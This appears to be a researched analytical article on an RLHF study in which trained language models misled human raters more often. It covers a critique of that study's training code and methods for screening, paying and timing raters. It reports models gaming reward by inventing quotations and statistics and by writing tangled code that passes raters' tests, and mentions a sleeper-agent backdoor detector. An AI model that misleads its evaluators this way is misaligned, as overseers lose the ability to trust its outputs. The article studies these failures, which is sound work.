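Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, both models are right on 250, both are wrong on 450, and only one is right on 300. If a study samples 100, 100 and 50 questions from these groups, reweighting gives each sampled question a weight of 2.5, 4.5 or 6 respectively, the number of questions it represents in the full set.

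The paper's formulas contain a misprint. They define rater error as R* ≠ R-train, and a false positive as R* = 0 with R-train = 1. Taken literally, both would measure the training reward's mistakes instead of people's. The accompanying text describes human verdicts and states that the main results use only real people, so R-train should clearly read R-human.

### Higher approval, mostly for wrong answers

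Approval, rater error and the false positive rate rose in all three setups.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Rater error, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
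| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the change in raters' error rates | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The abstract reports that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the reading figure comes from the task-specific reward. Each rate rose by about 60% relative to its starting value.

Both reading setups began from the same model, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. The matched questions depend on which ones the trained model also got wrong, so the two comparisons probably used different questions. The gap of nearly six points shows roughly how much the choice of questions and raters can affect the rate, and it is much smaller than the rises after training.

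The published figures also allow a check that the paper doesn't make. If p is correctness, A is approval and E is rater error, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is:

(A + E − p) / 2

A + E, the approval rate plus the evaluators' error rate, counts every wrong but accepted answer twice, once as an approval and once as an error, and every right answer once. Subtracting the share of right answers and halving the result gives the share of wrong but accepted answers. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and error by 7.4, and Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8. The share of wrong but accepted answers therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points, which accounts for almost all of the rise in approval.

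The same holds for programming if correctness stayed about level, as the paper indicates. With the task-specific reward, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Their final error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than chance. If about half the answers were right, raters accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. Greater leniency alone can't explain this, because a rater who accepts more of everything still accepts right answers at least as often as wrong ones.

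Wen and colleagues considered whether a few gullible raters or a lack of effort could explain the results. Most raters did worse on the trained model's answers, including nine of the ten who judged programs, though with only ten raters the programming result only just reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05. As for effort, the programming raters worked slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tried a slightly wider range of tests. The reading raters used all three minutes for both models, so their times can't show whether one model's answers needed more checking.

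### Invented quotations and tangled programs

Both reading models invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing. One question was what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. The starting model gave some general reasoning, while the trained model gave what looked like passages from the text, with named economists and a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. A rater accepted the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

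Raters also caught the starting model contradicting itself. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the model more often kept to a single line of argument, even when its answer was wrong.

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests. These programs also had more complex branching and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make a program easier to follow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

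Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector was based on one that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when its prompt contained a trigger. The new detector did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. The team concluded that methods tested on models deliberately trained to mislead may fail on models that became misleading by accident. Alternatively, the RLHF-trained model may have had no internal sign of deception to find, because it was just bad at the harder problems.

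### What the training code left out

Chandna and colleagues posted their critique in December 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a year after the same conference published the original paper. They had wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, they reproduced the published pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

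However, their trained models gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", for about 98% of questions. The published starting model was almost as one-sided, answering "B" 88.5% of the time. If "B" is the right answer to half the questions, a model that always gives the same letter scores 50% regardless of their content. Chandna and colleagues put the original model's accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% after.

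Chandna's team traced the problem to the inputs. The code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but the code used less than an eighth of that. The team then gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. They report that it was not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly from the full stories, so its judgement is good but not perfect.

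These figures leave the model very little room to become more accurate. A model that gets every answerable training question right and guesses on the rest would score 11.4% + 88.6% / 2, or about 56%, and the starting model already scored about 52%. Careful reading could therefore add only about four points, though a model might do somewhat better by picking up hints in the wording of the options. By contrast, the model's arguments could become much more persuasive.

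The reward models could not correct this because their input included only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument. Without the story, they had no way to distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither limitation, which is slightly too strong. An appendix table omits the story from its list of the task-specific reward model's inputs. But the table also omits the story from the inputs to the model in training, even though that model received a shortened version. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for abbreviations, and the table does not indicate the 482-token limit.

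The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which affected about 35% of them according to the critique's summary and about 30% according to its detailed analysis. It also limited the model's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to write dense code to fit the limit, which would make its programs harder to read regardless of what raters preferred.

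Wen and colleagues also trained a control arm on the true reward, and its results provide some evidence against this explanation. They mention no different length limits for that arm. If the limits were the same and were the main cause, the control arm's programs should have misled raters about as often. Instead, the false positive rate rose much less, and raters' confidence matched the programs' correctness better than before. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result.

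### The re-run with full stories

For their own experiment, Chandna and colleagues made three main changes:

- They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in an entire story.
- They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model.
- They had the model reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. These now asked whether the answer was correct and explained that a program marks which quotations are genuine.

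In the re-run, accuracy rose along with the reward, but the critique gives two sets of figures for the rise. Accuracy goes from 49% to 72% in a note comparing the re-run with the original study, and from 36% to 70% in the appendix on the training curves. Since guessing would give 50%, a model that always completed its answer would be unlikely to score only 36%. Early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer, and these unfinished responses may explain the lower starting figure. If so, part of the 34-point rise came from learning to finish an answer. The 23-point rise is the safer estimate of the improvement in reading, although the critique doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ.

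To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but once again shortened the stories and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories must have contributed much of the improvement. But even without the full stories, accuracy no longer fell during training.

That second finding conflicts with the critique's summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Something else, either the newer model or the new instructions, was enough to stop the fall in accuracy. The team also had to adjust the learning rate and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a stronger penalty can itself limit over-optimisation. They did not test these changes separately. Each run used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and the team had a small academic budget.

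Chandna and colleagues reply that it hardly matters which change was responsible, because the original result is fragile if a newer model or a modest change of instructions is enough to remove the effect. This is a fair argument against generalising from the study, but it depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking, in which reward must rise and accuracy must fall. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance may still have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, which is enough for exploitation. Even in the original study, correctness fell by only 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 250 questions.

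The re-run has two larger gaps. It covered only the general reward for reading, one of the three setups. It also had no human raters, so it leaves open whether people would have accepted more or fewer of the new model's wrong answers. The new model was right 72% of the time, but its remaining mistakes could be more convincing than before.

### The original team's reply

The online version of the critique by Chandna and colleagues includes a reply from Wen's team, who defend the study on three points.

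On the shortened stories, the team say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. Leading laboratories may be able to afford full-length training, but many other companies can't. As the team say, this is a reason to study the effects of cutting inputs. It is a weaker reason to call the result typical of RLHF, because a developer who noticed that nearly nine in ten questions had become unanswerable would presumably fix the data.

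The original researchers say they deliberately left the story out of what the task-specific reward model saw, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. They add that judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as an opposing debater or a program that verified quotations, whereas the reward model had only the argument.

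The study's human data partly support both sides. Raters had the full story but judged only 57% to 59% of the starting model's answers correctly, so three minutes with the text helped them little. A reward model that ignores the text may therefore imitate such raters reasonably well. But a person can search the story for a suspicious quotation, and training on feedback from people who sometimes do this would somewhat discourage a model from inventing quotations.

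The raters' haste may justify using a poorly informed reward model, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model being trained. This left the model with less information than its human raters, whereas the usual worry about RLHF is that the model has more.

The dispute over intent is partly about words. Wen's team point out that they never instructed the model to deceive, never fine-tuned it on deceptive examples and never explicitly rewarded deception. They call the study a "model organism", meaning an experiment that creates a problem in a simple form to study it, and they describe the reward's flaws as part of the design. Chandna's team consider these flaws bugs and argue that the result belongs with the intentionally misleading models. But if the flaws were bugs, they were not intended either. The label matters less than how closely the training resembles what developers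 do.

### Two claims that need different evidence

The study makes two claims, and the critique affects them very differently.

One claim is that the study's raters accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained. The re-run didn't test this. Raters judged both models under the same conditions without knowing which was which, and faults in the training code can't change the verdicts they gave. The claim covers only two tasks, tight deadlines and small models from 2023, but the critique gives no reason to reject it.

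The other claim is that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The critique casts serious doubt on this for the reading task, because neither the model nor the reward had the information needed to favour true answers. The programming result is less affected by missing text, but its reward came from a rule instead of from people. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that deployed systems that learned from users' reactions have already misled people.

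Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between behavioural evidence, about what a model does, functional evidence, about the effects of its behaviour, and causal evidence, about why the behaviour happens. Fluri co-wrote both that paper and the critique. The fall in raters' accuracy is functional evidence, and it comes from real people, as the paper recommends for claims about effects on humans. The claim about ordinary RLHF is causal, so supporting it requires researchers to vary the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

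Later citations can easily merge the two claims. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of open models, calls the study by Wen's team its closest predecessor and summarises it as showing that models learn to mislead evaluators without being trained to. A more cautious summary would be that one training procedure, with incomplete inputs in the reading task, produced answers that misled people more often.

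Neither team ran the experiment that would best separate the explanations. The table shows which combinations they tried for the reading task.

| | Reward model doesn't see the story | Reward model sees the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the first 482 tokens | Original study; partial re-run with the newer model | Not tested |
| Model sees the full story | Not tested | Re-run with full stories |

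The lower-left combination is the most relevant to the usual worry about RLHF, because the model could find the right answer but the reward could depend only on how convincing the argument sounded. Training might still improve accuracy if true answers are easier to defend. If the model instead kept giving wrong answers and got better at defending them, missing information could not explain the errors. A full test would run all four combinations with the same model, instructions and training settings, and would have people judge the results.

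### Checks on a training run

A reader can look for the same kinds of fault in other studies, although some of the checks require the code or training data.

1. **Read some complete inputs.** A paper may describe the intended design while the code does something else. Researchers should publish a few examples exactly as the model and the reward model received them. Summary statistics can miss the problem. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a test of deception in language models whose makers report 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to establish the truth.

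2. **Calculate the best achievable score.** If a share s of the questions is answerable from the input and each question has k options, a model that guesses on the rest can expect to score s + (1 − s) / k. When this is barely above the starting score, flat accuracy is no evidence that the reward diverted the model from improving.

3. **Test what the reward could detect.** Researchers can give an expert, or a much stronger model, exactly what the reward model sees and ask which answers are right. If the expert does no better than chance, the reward can't favour correct answers except by luck or through clues in their style. A study may use such a reward deliberately, but it should say so and explain which real raters the reward represents.

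4. **Count the answers.** A simple tally of "A" and "B" would have exposed the one-sided starting model. A one-sided model can also weaken blinding. If one checkpoint nearly always answers "A" and the other "B", raters may learn to recognise them. Researchers should compare accuracy with that of a program that always gives the same answer.

5. **Look for cut-off outputs.** Researchers should report how many responses reach the length limit, before and after training, and how many reference solutions would fit within it. Otherwise, a change in style that looks like an attempt to confuse raters may only be a way to save space.

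6. **Check what the control arm can reveal.** Wen and colleagues took the rise in correctness under the true reward as a sign that their training code worked. It does suggest that the learning algorithm worked. But that arm didn't use a reward model, so it couldn't reveal that the reward models lacked the story. A second control, with an informed reward model in place of the uninformed one, would have tested that part.

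7. **Change one thing at a time, and repeat the run.** A new model, new instructions and new training settings can each remove an effect or create one. Even the scoring can matter. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical outputs from a different kind of misalignment experiment, the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the judging and how it treated borderline scores.

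## Recruiting and screening raters

The choice of raters could change the verdicts that Wen and colleagues collected, though faults in the training code could not. Before a verdict enters the final dataset, a rater has to see an invitation, accept the pay, meet the entry requirements, pass a test and finish the work. People drop out at every step, and researchers remove others. Whether this biases the result depends on which population the researchers want to describe. If a company screens its own raters strictly, a study of that workforce should screen in the same way, but a study of ordinary users should not.

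### Platforms and approval scores

Many researchers recruit through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites where people do short tasks for pay. They often require a high approval score, the share of a person's past submissions that clients accepted. Recchia and colleagues required at least 97% for their first study.

High scores don't guarantee good raters. In 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each and a required score above 98% (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using a language model to write answers, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

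A worker's approval score is almost no help in detecting AI use, partly because clients rarely reject submissions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their submissions. Clients approved 99.6% of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help and 99.7% of the others.

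Differences between platforms partly reflect how researchers use them. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a comparison of five platforms in which CloudResearch did well in only one of two studies. The researchers had turned off its recommended quality filters, and the data improved when they repeated the comparison with the filters on. With careful vetting, Mechanical Turk and Prolific can give similar results. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the two platforms' average ratings of video clips, although people on Prolific penalized frozen frames more.

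Raters from these platforms also differ from ordinary users. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) points out that many people on Prolific have experience judging AI outputs and an incentive to pay attention, unlike a student who asks a chatbot for help before an exam. A Prolific sample may therefore be harder to fool than the users it is meant to represent.

### Crowdworkers, students and specialists

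Self-reported expertise is not a reliable way to find specialists. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Native English speakers recruited online were right 68.5% of the time if they claimed expertise in English and 69.0% if they didn't. Local students with training in English scored 80.8%, although English was not their first language. Claimed expertise didn't predict accuracy, probably because the platform's question about "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

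Crowdworkers can also rate more generously than specialists. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. If the same holds for correctness, a study with crowdworkers will find a higher false positive rate than one with specialists for the same answers.

### How exclusions change the false positive rate

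Researchers often test applicants on practice answers with known verdicts and reject those who do badly. Wen and colleagues cut their reading raters from 45 to 35, mainly by removing people who blindly agreed with the model. They cut their programming raters from 20 to 10 by removing people who were careless or submitted ChatGPT-style verdicts. But a real workforce may include people who agree blindly, and a model in training can earn reward by convincing them, so a sample that excludes them is harder to fool than that workforce.

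Suppose raters fall into four equal groups and everyone judges the same number of wrong answers from each model. The numbers are invented.

| Raters | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Most credulous quarter | 60% | 90% |
| Second quarter | 40% | 60% |
| Third quarter | 30% | 45% |
| Most sceptical quarter | 10% | 25% |
| All raters | 35% | 55% |
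| All except the most credulous quarter | 27% | 43% |

Excluding the most credulous quarter of raters lowers the final false positive rate from 55% to 43%, and the increase from 20 points to about 17. Removing the people who accept the most wrong answers always lowers the final rate, but it can make the increase larger or smaller. If the most credulous quarter had accepted 96% of wrong answers before training and 100% afterwards, their rate could hardly have risen, and the overall increase would be 13.5 points with them and about 17 without them.

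A short test also misclassifies some raters. Suppose it contains five wrong answers, and researchers exclude anyone who accepts at least four. Someone who normally accepts 40% of wrong answers would fail about 9% of the time, and someone who normally accepts 90% would pass about 8% of the time.

If 80% of the answers in a screening test are right, a rater who accepts every answer scores 80% and may pass. Researchers can catch such raters by scoring them separately on the right and wrong answers, or by checking whether they keep choosing the same option. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand online shoppers, excluded several workers for this kind of repetition, including one who chose the same option 5,540 times out of 7,644.

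### Hidden test questions and dropout

Screening can continue during the main task if researchers mix in questions with known answers. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), each set of 30 posts included three containing an instruction to choose a particular label, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who missed two. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a stricter routine, in which researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed such checks and had other raters redo their work.

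An attention check that tells raters which button to press catches those who aren't reading. If the hidden check instead asks raters to judge a persuasive wrong answer, it also catches those who read carefully and were convinced. Excluding these careful raters removes some of the errors the researchers want to count.

When separate groups of raters judge the two models, *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (2023) warns that excluding raters based on attention checks made after the treatment can undo the randomisation. If the trained model writes longer answers, more of its raters may get tired and fail the checks. Those who remain will be unusually attentive, which makes the trained model look less misleading than it is. Researchers can avoid this by measuring attention before anyone sees a model's answer. Having every rater judge both models also keeps the comparison fair, though only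 for the kind of people who remain.

*On the statistical analysis of studies with attention checks* treats careless answers as measurement error and estimates what the effect would be if everyone paid attention. That estimate is suitable for studying how persuasive an answer is, but not for studying a workforce, because a model can exploit raters' inattention as well as their poor judgement.

Raters who drop out create the same problem as exclusions, but the direction of the bias is harder to predict. If pay is a fixed amount per answer, careful raters earn less per hour and may leave first, which would make the remaining sample easier to fool. If bored raters leave first, the effect would be the opposite. Researchers can look for a pattern by comparing the verdicts dropouts gave before leaving with other raters' verdicts on the same answers.

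### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

Ouyang and colleagues gave a screening test to people who applied to be raters for InstructGPT, a set of models trained from GPT-3. They judged a set of outputs themselves, then looked for applicants who flagged the same ones as sensitive and ranked answers in a similar order. They also scored sample answers that applicants wrote, and asked which topics and cultural groups each applicant could judge. Their rough cut-offs were 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but the final choice was subjective.

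Choosing raters this way can hide errors that they share with the researchers. If the researchers, like the lawyer in the earlier example, never look up citations, an applicant who looks them up and rejects an invented court case is more likely to fail the test. The remaining raters' high agreement with the researchers will then look like a sign of quality.

The held-out raters came from the same two suppliers as the screened raters but had not taken a screening test. They preferred the trained models about as often as the screened raters did, so screening probably didn't create that preference. Screening also didn't produce a visibly more consistent group, since the held-out raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters.

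*Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that 53% of these raters were from Southeast Asia and 75% were under 35, but the figures come from a voluntary survey that only 19 people answered. OpenAI published no such information for GPT-4.

The researchers' own judgement may also be an unreliable standard. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73%. Excluding the raters with the lowest agreement did not help.

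Raters who agree strongly with one another may still be judging the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, re-examined ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd was fairly consistent. But the crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality rated).

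The summaries came from 16 systems. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. A crowd like this might see no difference between a model before and after training, even if the model had changed a great deal. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The experts had also seen one another's scores before giving their final ratings, which may have made them agree more.

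Some researchers screen raters by removing those who disagree with the others. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested such filters on two datasets in which 15% and 19% of the participants were known spammers. The filters often removed honest people with minority views, and worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of participants. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than choose at random.

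These were questions of opinion, where honest people can differ. In a study of exploitation, most raters may accept a persuasive wrong answer. The few who reject it then look unreliable, and removing them makes the sample easier to fool.

### Raters who hand the work to an AI

When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed Prolific workers, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. The researchers also analyzed ChatGPT histories donated by people who used it at least weekly. About 68% of these donors had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The true share of assisted submissions could be higher, because most donors also used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because the donors didn't include people who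 rarely use ChatGPT.

People rating long AI answers may use AI more than participants in the average study. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, participants were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, so higher pay alone won't prevent it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work, and one laboratory described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) saw signs of it in up to 45% of submissions. Small panels are especially exposed. If one rater in 20 is a heavy AI user, a panel of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one.

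Estimates of how many participants are AI agents completing whole studies on their own vary widely. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to detect agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Sehgal and colleagues cite *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* as finding at most 1% on most platforms. Two of that study's researchers work for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, though an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous.

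Some people who train commercial models also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which described projects with more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it bans language models and removes anyone it catches using them. The report does not give the rate of AI use, and the dismissals include only people who were caught.

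Raters' use of AI can bias a study in either direction. A rater who consults an AI that is better at finding errors will be harder to fool than one working alone. If the rater consults the model under test, the replies may defend the original mistakes and make the rater easier to fool.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. Random verdicts make exploitation harder to detect. If a share r of verdicts is random and half of those accept the answer, a false positive rate of F is measured as (1 − r)F + r/2. With 20% random verdicts, a rise from 30% to 50% would be measured as a rise from 34% to 50%.

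### Detecting AI use

According to Cox, the people who check contractors' work look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion times. They must not use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or tell contractors which signs raised suspicion.

Completion time may be a poor way to detect raters who use AI. Participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their main test flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or who had pasted text into every open question. They also asked participants directly whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 39% admitted using it. Nobody on Prolific did, although the test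 had flagged some Prolific participants.

Simple open questions also helped flag possible AI use. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of suspected AI users wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used AI, so these clues can justify checking a rater further but not accusing them.

Attempts to prevent raters from using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number flagged for it fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI. Another 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

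Most of these methods depend on typed text, but raters often only click a verdict. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or short exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't cover. A video check can stop automated agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test that 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of agents passed. A video check wouldn't stop a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot for the verdict.

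Researchers can flag raters who select and copy the text of an answer, as in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, or disable copying, as Wen and colleagues did for programs. A screenshot gets around both, so requiring a short typed reason for each verdict and recording the keystrokes also helps. Researchers can also have popular chatbots judge the same answers and look for raters who repeat the chatbots' mistakes unusually often. Because a few people account for most AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms also track warning signs for each worker across studies.

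### What to report

Published papers often leave out the details needed to judge these biases. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers often reported how people were recruited and how much work they did, but often omitted their training, pay, language skills and levels of agreement, especially when the task was to evaluate a model.

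A study of exploitation should report:

- the platform, dates, pay and entry requirements;
- how many people the researchers invited and screened, how many failed the test, dropped out or lost their place later, and how many remained;
- each exclusion rule, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results;
- the hit rate and false positive rate with and without the excluded raters.

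The last item is impossible if people who fail the qualification test never judge the main answers, so researchers can let a random sample of them continue. If 20 of 80 applicants fail, ten of the 20 could judge the same answers as everyone else, and their judgments would count twice in the results without exclusions. With the rates in the earlier table, the study would report a rise from 27% to 43% among raters who passed the test, and from 35% to 55% among all applicants.

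## Time limits, pay and tools: how closely a study resembles real rating work

Raters who pass the screening still work under conditions that the researchers choose. A rater with 45 seconds and no calculator may approve an error that the same person would catch with ten minutes and a search engine. A study's false positive rate therefore depends on the working conditions as well as on the model. The more closely those conditions match the ones commercial raters work under, the more the result applies to commercial RLHF.

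### What commercial raters report

Public information about commercial rating is patchy, and much of it comes from workers who talk to journalists or unions. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that raters for Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task such as comparing an AI's answer with its sources.

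More recent accounts give more detail about pay and supervision than about time limits. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes GlobalLogic, a contractor with about 1,400 raters working on Google's products. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $20 for "super raters", who did the same kind of work but usually had an advanced degree. Managers told one team to expect a heavier workload after layoffs. Content moderators had to maintain 97% accuracy, and the company discouraged them from asking one another too many questions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the working conditions of US data workers.

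Other commercial work is much slower. Ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the work of a contractor for the data company Mercor, under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Experiments with quick verdicts reveal little about this kind of feedback. A model trained on such criteria might learn to satisfy them all without doing the job well, which is a different problem from raters rushing.

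| Account | Task | Time for each item | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Judge a mathematics solution | 45 seconds at most | No calculator, scratch paper or internet |
| Wen and colleagues | Judge an answer about a story | 3 minutes at most | The full story |
| Wen and colleagues | Judge a program | 10 minutes at most | Could run the program |
| McAleese and colleagues | Review code in writing | Median of about 50 minutes | Could run code and read manuals |
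| Popular Science | Judge a Bard answer | Sometimes as little as 3 minutes | The answer's sources |
| Ifeng | Write a question, an ideal answer and criteria | Several hours | Not described |

The 50-minute reviews come closest to documented production work, because the reviewers belonged to the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. But the Bard report describes commercial work with a limit similar to the three-minute one. No single time limit represents the whole industry, so researchers should say which kind of work they are imitating.

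### What a short limit can stand for

One objection to short time limits is that they cause errors careful raters wouldn't make. To build the *QuALITY* reading dataset, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had five people try each question. They read the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the story and five more to answer. Most of the five chose a wrong option on about half the questions, which the researchers labelled "hard". New readers without the short limit got 89.1% of a sample of hard questions right by majority vote. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the effect of the time limit, because the hard questions were selected for being ones that most of the hurried group got wrong. Still, a study that gave raters 45 seconds with these stories would mostly measure the effects of rushing.

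The argument for short limits is that they simulate tasks too long for anyone to check. A rater with three minutes for a 15-minute story is in a similar position to an engineer with one afternoon to check a month's code. Researchers can't easily study the engineer, because someone else would have to spend the month producing gold labels. With the story, they can get reliable gold labels and still give the rater too little time to check most of the text. Kirchner and colleagues told their raters that they might not have time to read everything and that this was "by design".

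The comparison works only if raters are short of time rather than knowledge. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers had no short time limit but still missed bugs because of gaps in their knowledge. The researchers' critic model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". Without a total to compare it with, this count doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that commercial raters approve faulty answers outside experiments too.

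### Assigning time limits at random

Both sides of this dispute can agree that hurried raters make more mistakes. To study exploitation, researchers need to know whether the difference between the model before and after training disappears when raters have more time. They can find out by randomly assigning each answer a time limit. The table shows invented false positive rates on the matched subset, with two possible results for the trained model.

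| Time limit | Before training | After training: gap closes | After training: gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 15% | 17% | 36% |

If the gap closes when raters have half an hour, training mainly taught the model to exploit their lack of time. The finding would still matter for commercial work done in three minutes, and giving raters more time would fix the problem. If the gap remains, the trained model's errors are harder to find even with half an hour. A researcher who tested only the three-minute limit would see the same 20-point rise in both cases.

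The time limits tested have to cover the range in which extra time makes a difference. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot, and accuracy hardly changed. This doesn't show that time is unimportant, since even two minutes is far too short to read a QuALITY story. The longer limits also came in later rounds, when raters had more practice. In the main study, the limit was 90 seconds but the median rater finished in 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the materials provided, and raising a limit does little for raters who stop before they reach it.

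By contrast, Wen and colleagues' raters used all three minutes allowed for the reading task and averaged more than nine of the ten minutes allowed for programs. Those limits probably constrained them, so both tasks are good candidates for a randomised test.

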